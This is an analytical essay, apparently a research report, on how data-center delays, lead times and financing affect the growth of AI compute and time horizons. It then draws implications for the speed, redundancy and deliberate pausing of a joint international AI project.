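One late building matters less when the work is spread over several sites. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes five data centers under development for Anthropic, with 1,428 megawatts in total. The largest has 430 megawatts, so if only that one is late, 70% of the capacity still arrives on time. If each site has a one-in-three chance of being late, the average share of late sites is a third whether there is one site or five. But the chance that all of them are late falls from 33% with one site to 0.4% with five,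 if the delays are independent. The delays aren't entirely independent, since the sites may need the same chips and transformers. A training run that spans several sites also needs a method that works over slow connections, such as training on loosely connected groups of chips, which Google DeepMind has simulated.

A developer can also train a smaller model on the chips that have arrived. This works best when the developer has found improvements in post-training, as OpenAI had before GPT-5.

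Better algorithms could also close the gap. The developer would need to get 1.32 times as much out of each chip (2.5/1.9), which is about three months of progress if algorithmic efficiency triples every year. But the plan already includes the usual progress in algorithms, so only an additional gain would make up for the missing compute.

### Constant slips and growing slips

If every data center opens 3.6 months late, the developer stays 3.6 months behind schedule, but its compute still grows as fast as planned. If the delay grows by 3.6 months every year, because larger sites run later than smaller ones, compute grows more slowly than planned. The table continues the example for four years.

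| End of year | Planned compute | Constant slip of 0.3 years | Slip that grows by 0.3 years a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 11.9 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 39.1 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

A constant delay and a growing delay look identical after one year. After four years, a developer with a constant delay has 76% of its planned compute, while one with a growing delay has 33% and is 1.2 years behind. The second developer's compute grows by a factor of 1.9 a year instead of 2.5. A forecaster who has seen only one late year therefore can't tell which case applies, and needs to know whether delays get longer as projects get larger.

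### Epoch AI's argument about lead times

In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Epoch AI argues that delays in large construction projects predict the pace of AI training programs. It estimates that lead times, from planning a project to using the result, rise with the amount invested.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
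| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investment rises about ten-thousandfold from the first row to the last, or four tenfold steps, and the lead time rises by four or five years. Epoch AI therefore estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

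Longer lead times alone would not cause much delay if investors ordered everything early. But Epoch AI expects investors to be cautious, because nobody knows how profitable the next generation of models will be. They would pay for a smaller increase and see the returns from the resulting product before deciding on the next one, rather than pay for a thousandfold increase at once. The longer each project takes, the longer they wait to see those returns.

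Epoch AI uses OpenAI as an example. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was multiplying it by about 2.2 each year. On that trend, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Epoch AI thinks longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

A simple calculation gives about the same date. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes about 5.3 steps of 2.2 times. Each step is about a third of a tenfold increase, so if the first takes a year, each later one takes about 0.34 years longer than the one before. The total is

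5.3 + 0.34 × 5.3²/2 ≈ 10 years,

compared with 5.3 years without the delays. If investors placed every order on the original dates instead of waiting for results, the delays would not build up in this way. The trillion dollars' worth would arrive only about 1.8 years late, around 2032. So most of the five-year delay comes from the assumption that investors wait.

The estimate of a year per tenfold increase is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the same article, Epoch AI estimates 8 months and considers 4 months plausible. Using 8 months in the calculation above would put the trillion-dollar date at about 2034, and using 4 months would put it at about 2032. Epoch AI also notes that developers could shorten lead times by applying for permits before they have funding, and that benchmarks might one day let investors judge a model's value before its release.

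The argument is about a developer's total compute, but Epoch AI expected that developers could keep increasing the compute of their training runs fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of that total.

### How the argument fits the data from 2026

If lead times were already slowing investment, growth in compute should have fallen by late 2026, but Epoch AI's data from that year mostly show fast growth. The figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, *Data Insights* and *AI scaling*.

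| What is growing | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the largest data center | 10 months | 2.3× |
| Compute of the chips sold worldwide each quarter | 9 months | 2.5× |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | about 7.6 months | 3× |
| Compute of the largest data center | 7 months | 3.3× |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 6 months | 4× |

The largest site's compute grows faster than its power because new chips' computing per watt increases about 1.4-fold each year. Power is therefore the better measure of how fast construction is growing.

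OpenAI's spending is the closest test, because Epoch AI used the company as its example. OpenAI was spending about $13 billion a year on compute in mid-2025. On the slowing path, it would reach $50 billion a year in the second half of 2027. But *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. That would put OpenAI more than a year ahead of the slowing path, and also ahead of the original trend.

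Two of the large sites that Epoch AI used to illustrate long lead times have also gone better than it suggested. In 2025 it estimated a lead time of four to five years for Meta's Hyperion campus, with completion in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) now projects completion in 2028. The campus in Abilene, Texas, aimed for 1.2 gigawatts in 2026, and in November it had 824 megawatts for its computers. Adding cooling and other losses at Epoch AI's standard ratios gives roughly 1 to 1.15 gigawatts, which is close to the target.

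Global sales of AI chips are growing more slowly than in 2023. New capacity grew about sixfold that year and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since, according to Epoch AI. Buyers rushed to get chips after the release of ChatGPT, which raised the 2023 figure, so the slowdown after that year isn't good evidence that lead times slowed sales growth. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's next chips.

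Plans for the largest sites support the argument more strongly. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected xAI's Colossus 2 to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July, and no site to exceed it until October 2027, when a Google site would reach 2 million. At the trend of one doubling every seven months, the record would have grown more than fourfold in that time. By January 2028, the plans reach 3.7 million, while the trend gives about 5 million, which puts the plans three or four months behind. The gap is larger for power. The largest site had 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, and the largest planned one should have 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. At one doubling every ten months, a site would reach that size around October 2027.

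These lists leave out sites that developers haven't started, some of which could open by 2028. However, the ranking still has Project Jupiter finishing in 2028, a year earlier than SemiAnalysis expects. The 2028 plans therefore suggest slower growth among the largest sites, but don't measure it.

The other half of the argument, that investors wait to see the returns on the previous generation, has less support so far. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. By August 2026, Epoch AI had found nearly $50 billion of debt for the program. About $34.5 billion was for Google's AI chips and $15.2 billion for the five data centers, which lenders financed before construction. Much of the money was in place before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026, so lenders didn't wait for those returns.

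The lenders asked for protection. Broadcom agreed to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the chip loans if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google gave similar support for the data center leases. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that was unprotected and would be repaid last. Broadcom and Google had more reason than the lenders to take the risk because they profit when Anthropic installs more chips. This arrangement could stop working if a large AI company failed to pay.

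A slowdown around the end of the decade is plausible even if every building opens on time. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its compute, and together they had 15–20% of it at the end of 2025. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* describes a case in which two companies with a 20% share quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's total, unless total investment accelerated. That would be difficult, because the capital spending of the five largest cloud companies was already on course to exceed the cash from their businesses in the third quarter of 2026, as Epoch AI reports.

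### What a compute slowdown would do to time horizons

An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the system completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. The research organisation METR devised the measure for software tasks and found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates how slower growth in compute would affect this trend.

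Their model has two parts. The time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of algorithms A. Algorithms improve faster when researchers have more compute for experiments, E, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If E grows steadily, algorithms settle into growing at λ/β times the growth rate of E. The growth of the time horizon is then

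growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + λ/β × growth of E),

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate halves the growth of the time horizon.

The researchers estimate γ at about 0.45 and use an earlier estimate for OpenAI of 0.95 for λ/β. At these values, a developer that trained on the example's 24% less compute would have a time horizon about 12% shorter with the same algorithms. Training compute accounts for 1/1.95, or 51%, of the growth, and experiments account for the rest. The example's loss is therefore 1.8 months if the late site affects only training. If the delay also affects experiments for long enough, the loss is the full 3.6 months, because algorithms in this model do not improve independently of compute.

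To check γ, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in the same family share algorithms. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after the researchers corrected for models that had too little training data for their size. But the test covers only two families. The researchers also measured the Llama horizons less carefully than METR usually does, and they inferred the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks.

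Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, in which growth slows around 2028. Systems that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the compute growth they need comes after the slowdown.

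The researchers tested other assumptions. If human researchers also contribute to better algorithms, halving compute growth cuts time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If extra compute brings diminishing returns, for which there is weak evidence in the data, the delay in reaching week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

Newer measurements make the four-year delay less likely. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the 80% horizon was doubling about every four months. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. At four months per doubling, AI systems would reach month-long tasks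 around the middle of 2027, before the projected slowdown in compute.

The model may not fully explain the faster trend. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and OpenAI's compute grew at nearly the same rate. But a time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold a year, while OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year. Something besides compute growth, such as better post-training, may have contributed more than before, although the measurements are too uncertain to be sure.

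### Whether algorithms or AI researchers could make up for missing compute

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute limits research and that adding researchers, human or AI, cannot get around the limit. They acknowledge that this is contestable. If AI systems did most AI research, progress might speed up without any new chips, a scenario called a software-only intelligence explosion. A late data center would then slow progress much less.

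Whether a lab can make up for a late data center by adding researchers depends on how easily their work can replace compute. With more researchers, the lab could design its experiments more carefully and get the same information from fewer experiments. But if every good idea needs a large test run, more ideas only lengthen the queue for compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well compute can substitute for researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years, so if the two are good substitutes, companies should have shifted their spending heavily towards compute. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Above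 1, compute and researchers are substitutes. Below 1, they are complements, meaning that each is needed to make good use of the other.

The answer depended on what counted as an input to research:

- When the input was compute, the elasticity was 2.58, so researchers could replace compute fairly easily.
- When the input was the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically no different from zero. Extra researchers would then add nothing without extra experiments.

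The two versions differ because models have grown, which has made experiments close to the frontier more expensive even though compute has become cheaper.

The data are too limited to distinguish between them. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the salaries. They also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development budget in 2024, which suggests that the ratio was very different, at least in that year. Although a wrong but constant ratio would not change the result much, Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate based on frontier experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. Whitfill's later forecast of time horizons therefore depends on an assumption that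 his earlier study could not settle.

Direct evidence that AI speeds up AI research was modest in 2025. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use was doubling about every month. That measures how much work the researchers give to AI systems, but not how much faster their research goes.

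AI systems that do research also need chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models their contribution as physical compute multiplied by how efficiently they use it. The paper distinguishes AI doing more research per chip from AI taking over tasks that only people could do before. Research requires all of its tasks to be done, so those left to people can slow it even when AI labor is abundant. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, which the paper notes could also be a bottleneck.

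A late data center would therefore reduce the number of AI researchers a company can run, as well as the number of experiments. In the example, 24% less compute means 24% fewer AI researchers, unless each needs less compute. That saving can be large. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as much agent work. To run as many AI researchers as it had planned, the developer in the example would need each unit of compute to support 1.32 times as much work as its plan assumed.

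## What the evidence implies for a joint international AI project

Like a private developer, a joint project would have to rent, take over or build its compute. People who propose joint projects seldom treat this choice as the main influence on speed. They mostly weigh the advantage of pooling many countries' compute against the drawback of having many governments make decisions.

### How fast the proposals expect to be

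The most ambitious estimate concerns a project run by one government. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) assume that the United States puts the country's AI compute under one organisation and spends about $244 billion a year on AI, the same share of its economy as it spent on NASA at the peak of the Apollo programme. By the end of 2027, it could then train a model with about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, roughly two years ahead of the trend. Pooling the compute would by itself gain about one year, because the largest project would have four to five times as much as before.

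Berg and Ho take money and political support for granted and look mainly at physical limits. The training run would need 7.4 gigawatts if it took place at one site. They think the government could use emergency powers to give the project priority for gas plants that companies already planned to open in 2027. But the largest data center had about 1 gigawatt in November 2026. At the recent rate of doubling every ten months, a site would reach 7.4 gigawatts around March 2029, so emergency powers would have to save more than a year on the part of a data center most prone to long delays. Splitting the run between sites would ease the problem. Berg and Ho also note that researchers have to test methods at increasing scales before a full run, which takes time however many chips they have.

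Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought see the same gain from pooling, but they list several things besides bureaucracy that could cancel it. Fewer competing teams might mean fewer new ideas. China might respond by pooling its own compute or by trying to slow the project, for example by blockading Taiwan. They don't quantify these effects.

William MacAskill's plan, also published by Forethought, would avoid much of the work of starting a new organisation. He models it on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that a small group of countries set up in the 1960s. Nine founding countries would fund the project and contract the development out to one or more existing companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone, which MacAskill expects to speed up decisions. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model,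 would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of at least six founders.

MacAskill wants the project to fund training runs 3 or 10 times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so a run three times larger is ahead of the trend by

ln(3)/ln(5) ≈ 0.68 years,

or about 8 months. A run ten times larger is about 17 months ahead.

A tenfold increase would need much more construction than a threefold one. If pooling multiplies the largest project's compute by four or five, the members could reach a threefold increase with existing chips, but not a tenfold one. Even the threefold increase would require the owners to give up their chips and the run to span several sites. MacAskill also wants only half of the project's data centers to be in the United States. The other founders have far less AI compute today, so the project would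 probably have to build data centers even for the smaller run.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has a plan for Europe that depends on construction from the start. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) proposed an institution with 200,000 Nvidia superchips, each containing two AI chips, on one to five campuses. It would need 470 megawatts, cost €30–35 billion over three years, and aim to match the compute of the leading companies by 2026. Juijn and colleagues considered renting chips from foreign cloud providers but thought it risky for Europe to depend on them. They also warned that bureaucracy must not hold the institution back while the industry moves "at breakneck speed".

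In the think tank's later blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) try to solve that problem through the design of the organisation. They would give programme directors wide freedom to choose and fund research, as the American defence research agency DARPA does. They recommend setting up the project as a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that they think could be as flexible as a start-up. An existing Joint Undertaking already runs the EU's largest AI infrastructure programme, so its record is a partial test of that claim.

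It is hard to find anyone who explicitly uses ITER's delays to predict the pace of a joint AI project. Brundage lists ITER among several analogies but draws no conclusion from its schedule, and Juijn and colleagues mention CERN for its scientific success. These proposals' doubts about speed concern bureaucracy in general. Brundage concedes that a joint project could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy, and suggests leaving work to companies wherever they do it better. He also warns that a member with a secret AI project could use its votes to slow down the joint one.

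### Three public projects in Europe

The closest example of joint training on an existing public machine is BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. A collaboration of more than a thousand researchers from many countries, which began in 2021, trained it on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay in about three and a half months, between March and July 2022. Involving many countries did not prevent a quick run. But BLOOM used only 384 GPUs, about a hundredth of the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5, and it was about the same size as OpenAI's GPT-3, released two years earlier.

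JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, shows how a joint project can be delayed when it needs a new machine. The EU and national governments jointly fund such machines through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). EuroHPC chose Jülich as the site in June 2022, under plans to have the machine in use around 2023 or 2024. It signed the main supply contract in October 2023, and the machine opened in September 2025, between nine months and two years late depending on the plan. Neither a large scale nor an unusual building explains the delay, because JUPITER has only about 24,000 AI chips and the builders used prefabricated modules for its data center.

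EuroHPC is now running the competition for AI gigafactories, much larger data centers that will sell computing time to companies, researchers and governments. Each must have at least three to four times as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful existing AI facilities, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* dates the plan to February 2025. The Commission expected four or five interested groups but received 77 proposals.

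The dates have slipped several times since then. Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects* reported that the formal competition should open by the end of 2025 and construction could start in 2026. EuroHPC JU later moved the opening to February 2026 "or later". The competition opened on 30 July 2026, and EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) set a 12 November deadline for bids. EuroHPC announced the latest extension on 25 November, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026).

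| Step | Earlier date | Date in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition opens | end of 2025 | opened 30 July 2026 |
| Bids for the larger sites | 12 November 2026 | 30 December 2026 |
| Bids for the medium-sized sites | 12 November 2026 | 4 February 2027 |
| Construction starts | 2026 | 2027 |

EuroHPC expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and wants them to begin operating within 18 months. That is the median time from land clearing to completion for an American data center, so it leaves little room for problems with power or permits. JUPITER, which has about a quarter of the 100,000 chips that a gigafactory may have, took 23 months from the supply contract to the opening. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible, hopes the projects will start within a year, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). If construction did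 not start until November 2027, an 18-month build would end in May 2029.

So far, nearly all of the delay comes from the number of parties involved. Virkkunen said that member states had asked for more time to arrange the money and contracts. EuroHPC said it extended the deadline for medium-sized sites because some governments had not finished their budget procedures. It extended the deadline for the larger sites to give bidders more time to prepare, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The gigafactory delay is clearer evidence than ITER that joint funding itself takes time, because gigafactories use chips that companies install every month.

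The program's funding is also less certain than its size suggests. El Derecho reports that Brussels expects up to €10 billion from public budgets and at least €20 billion from private investors. But *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion had been committed when the competition opened. Most of the rest depends on an EU budget that starts in 2028. By contrast, lenders covered nearly all of Anthropic's $50 billion building program within about nine months of its announcement.

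Weak demand may be another cause of the delays. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays a report, based on unnamed participants and industry experts, that few European companies want to rent chips to train their own models. EuroHPC wants the capacity split evenly between training and running models, while the experts put demand at about 30% for training and 70% for running them. If the experts are right, some of the delay comes from investors' doubts about the business, and a joint project that trained its own models would not have that problem.

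### A forecast for 24 months of building and 12 of training

The evidence on construction and training can be combined in an example. Suppose a joint project plans to spend 24 months building a data center and then 12 months training, a total of 36. Three forecasts use different assumptions:

1. Everything overruns by 65%, the average for nuclear plants. The project takes 36 × 1.65 ≈ 59 months.
2. Only the building overruns by 65%, and a quarter of the training time produces nothing useful. The project takes 24 × 1.65 + 12/0.75 ≈ 56 months.
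3. The project rents its compute after a wait of 3 months and loses the same share of its training. It takes 3 + 16 = 19 months.

The first two forecasts differ by less than four months, although one treats training as a construction project and the other doesn't. In both, most of the delay comes from building, which takes up two thirds of the plan. The third forecast is 37 months shorter than the second. In this example, the forecast depends much more on whether the project has to build than on whether its training runs as late as a nuclear plant.

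Most of the inputs are guesses. The 24 and 12 months are round numbers, and the 25% loss is the invented failure rate from the example of six runs a year. The 65% comes from real projects, but only the power supply of an AI data center resembles a one-off nuclear plant. The 3 months for renting would have been realistic in late 2026 for a few thousand chips, but not for tens of thousands. The table shows how the total changes with other guesses.

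| Assumption | Months to get compute | Months of training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on schedule | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| 65% overrun on everything | 39.6 | 19.8 | 59 |
| 65% overrun on the building, 25% of training lost | 39.6 | 16 | 56 |
| 44% overrun on the building (the average for dams), 25% of training lost | 34.6 | 16 | 51 |
| Compute rented after 15 months, 25% of training lost | 15 | 16 | 31 |
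| Compute rented after 3 months, 25% of training lost | 3 | 16 | 19 |

Renting is still faster than building even with a 15-month wait, but its advantage falls from about three years to about two. The faster version may also be a different project, since a few thousand chips are not enough to pretrain a frontier model from scratch.

The forecast also assumes that training work starts only after construction ends, which makes the delay from building look longer than it has to be. Data center halls can open one at a time, and researchers can run small experiments on rented chips before the main site is ready. If a third of the 16 months of training work took place during construction, the 56-month forecast would fall to about 50 months.

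More seriously, the forecasts omit the time governments need to reach an agreement. The EU will have taken about two years to go from announcing the gigafactories to choosing the winners. Adding 24 months to each forecast gives about 83, 80 and 43 months. A rented project might need less time because it doesn't have to choose sites, but its members would still have to agree on budgets, votes and access to the models.

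These totals are averages, and a forecaster should also give a range. For training, the range depends on the length of the runs. If each attempt is a 12-month run with a 25% chance of failure, the project has a 6% chance of needing more than two years. If the project instead needs six successful two-month runs, each with the same chance of failure, the average is still 16 months but the chance of needing more than two years is only about 1.4%, assuming that runs fail independently. The range is wider for the building because construction overruns have a fat tail, so a project that must build could take far longer than 56 months.

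These figures measure how long one project takes from its start, not how far behind private companies it would be. If those companies also build for 24 months and overrun by 65%, construction doesn't put the joint project further behind them. It falls behind because its members need time to agree and because established companies are already receiving earlier orders.

### A single project has no rival to cover its failures

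Among private companies, a rival often releases a better model soon after a leading company misses a date. If a joint project's training run failed, the effect on the frontier would depend on whether outside companies could still compete. Under MacAskill's proposal, member countries would agree to stop training frontier models outside the project, so if a six-month run failed on its last day, the frontier in those countries could go another six months without advancing. Juijn and colleagues would leave private companies free to continue, so the same failure would barely slow the frontier but would leave the project six months further behind it.

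A joint project could create internal rivals. Juijn and colleagues want 3 to 10 programmes to pursue different approaches at the same time, because trying them one after another would be too slow for Europe to catch up. Hadshar and Davidson think teams within one project might still race each other. MacAskill's proposed project could hire several companies, although he doesn't require it.

Parallel teams are slower because they divide the compute. If five teams split it equally, each could train a model only a fifth as large. With frontier compute growing fivefold a year, every team would be about a year behind a single pooled run, which is roughly all the time that pooling was expected to gain. Two teams would each lose only about five months. If each had an independent 25% chance of failure, the chance that both failed would be about 6%.

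The teams would duplicate less work if they competed only in the early stages. They could test different designs on small models and then combine their compute for the final run, but that run would again have no backup. For real protection, the project would have to keep some teams separate, including their data and software, and accept the duplicated work.

### Pausing on purpose

Some supporters want a joint project partly so that it can slow down. MacAskill thinks that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable as AI systems become capable of speeding up their own development. He accepts that his plan would bring advanced AI sooner because he thinks the added control over when to stop and start is worth it. Under Brundage's plan, members would secure their chips and data centers and agree on a safety plan before pooling resources to make models more capable. Companies would keep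 making progress in the meantime, so the joint project might look slow in its early years even if it was on schedule.

A measure of schedule overrun counts a pause for safety testing as a failure unless the plan includes it. If the 56-month project stopped for six months to test a model's safety, it would take 62 months, but the extra six would not reflect how well it was run. Past projects are also a poor guide to the length of a pause, because it depends on what the tests find and what the members decide. Forecasters can therefore estimate separately when the project could release a model and when its members would probably allow it.

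The members can pause without falling behind only while they have a lead, and an unplanned delay shortens that lead. A training run ten times larger than the trend gives the project a lead of about 17 months. If that run needs a new data center, planned for 24 months, a 65% overrun delays it by almost 16 months. If competitors outside the agreement keep to the trend, the lead falls to about a month and a half. The project would then have little time to pause, even if safety tests gave it reason to. The members therefore have a reason to prefer existing compute, even if the project doesn't aim to be fast.

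A lead doesn't guarantee that the members will use it to pause. Hadshar and Davidson point out that governments that centralise AI development to beat China may find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment.

The members might also stop the project for reasons unrelated to safety. MacAskill would give the leaders of all the founding countries access to switches that shut down the data centers, mainly to keep the United States from taking over the project. If any of the nine could act alone, and each had an independent 5% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one shutdown that year would be 37%. The 5% is invented, but the example shows that a safeguard against one member can make the schedule depend on all of them.

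The direct cost of a deliberate pause would be modest. At October 2026 rental prices, 100,000 H100s cost about $200 million a month, so three idle months would cost roughly $600 million, around 2% of the budget that Juijn and colleagues propose. Researchers could also use the chips during the pause to test the paused model and study how to make it safer. A project that rents its chips would need a contract that lasts through the pause. If the owner could cancel at short notice, as SpaceX can with Anthropic, it might take the chips back before the members were ready to resume.
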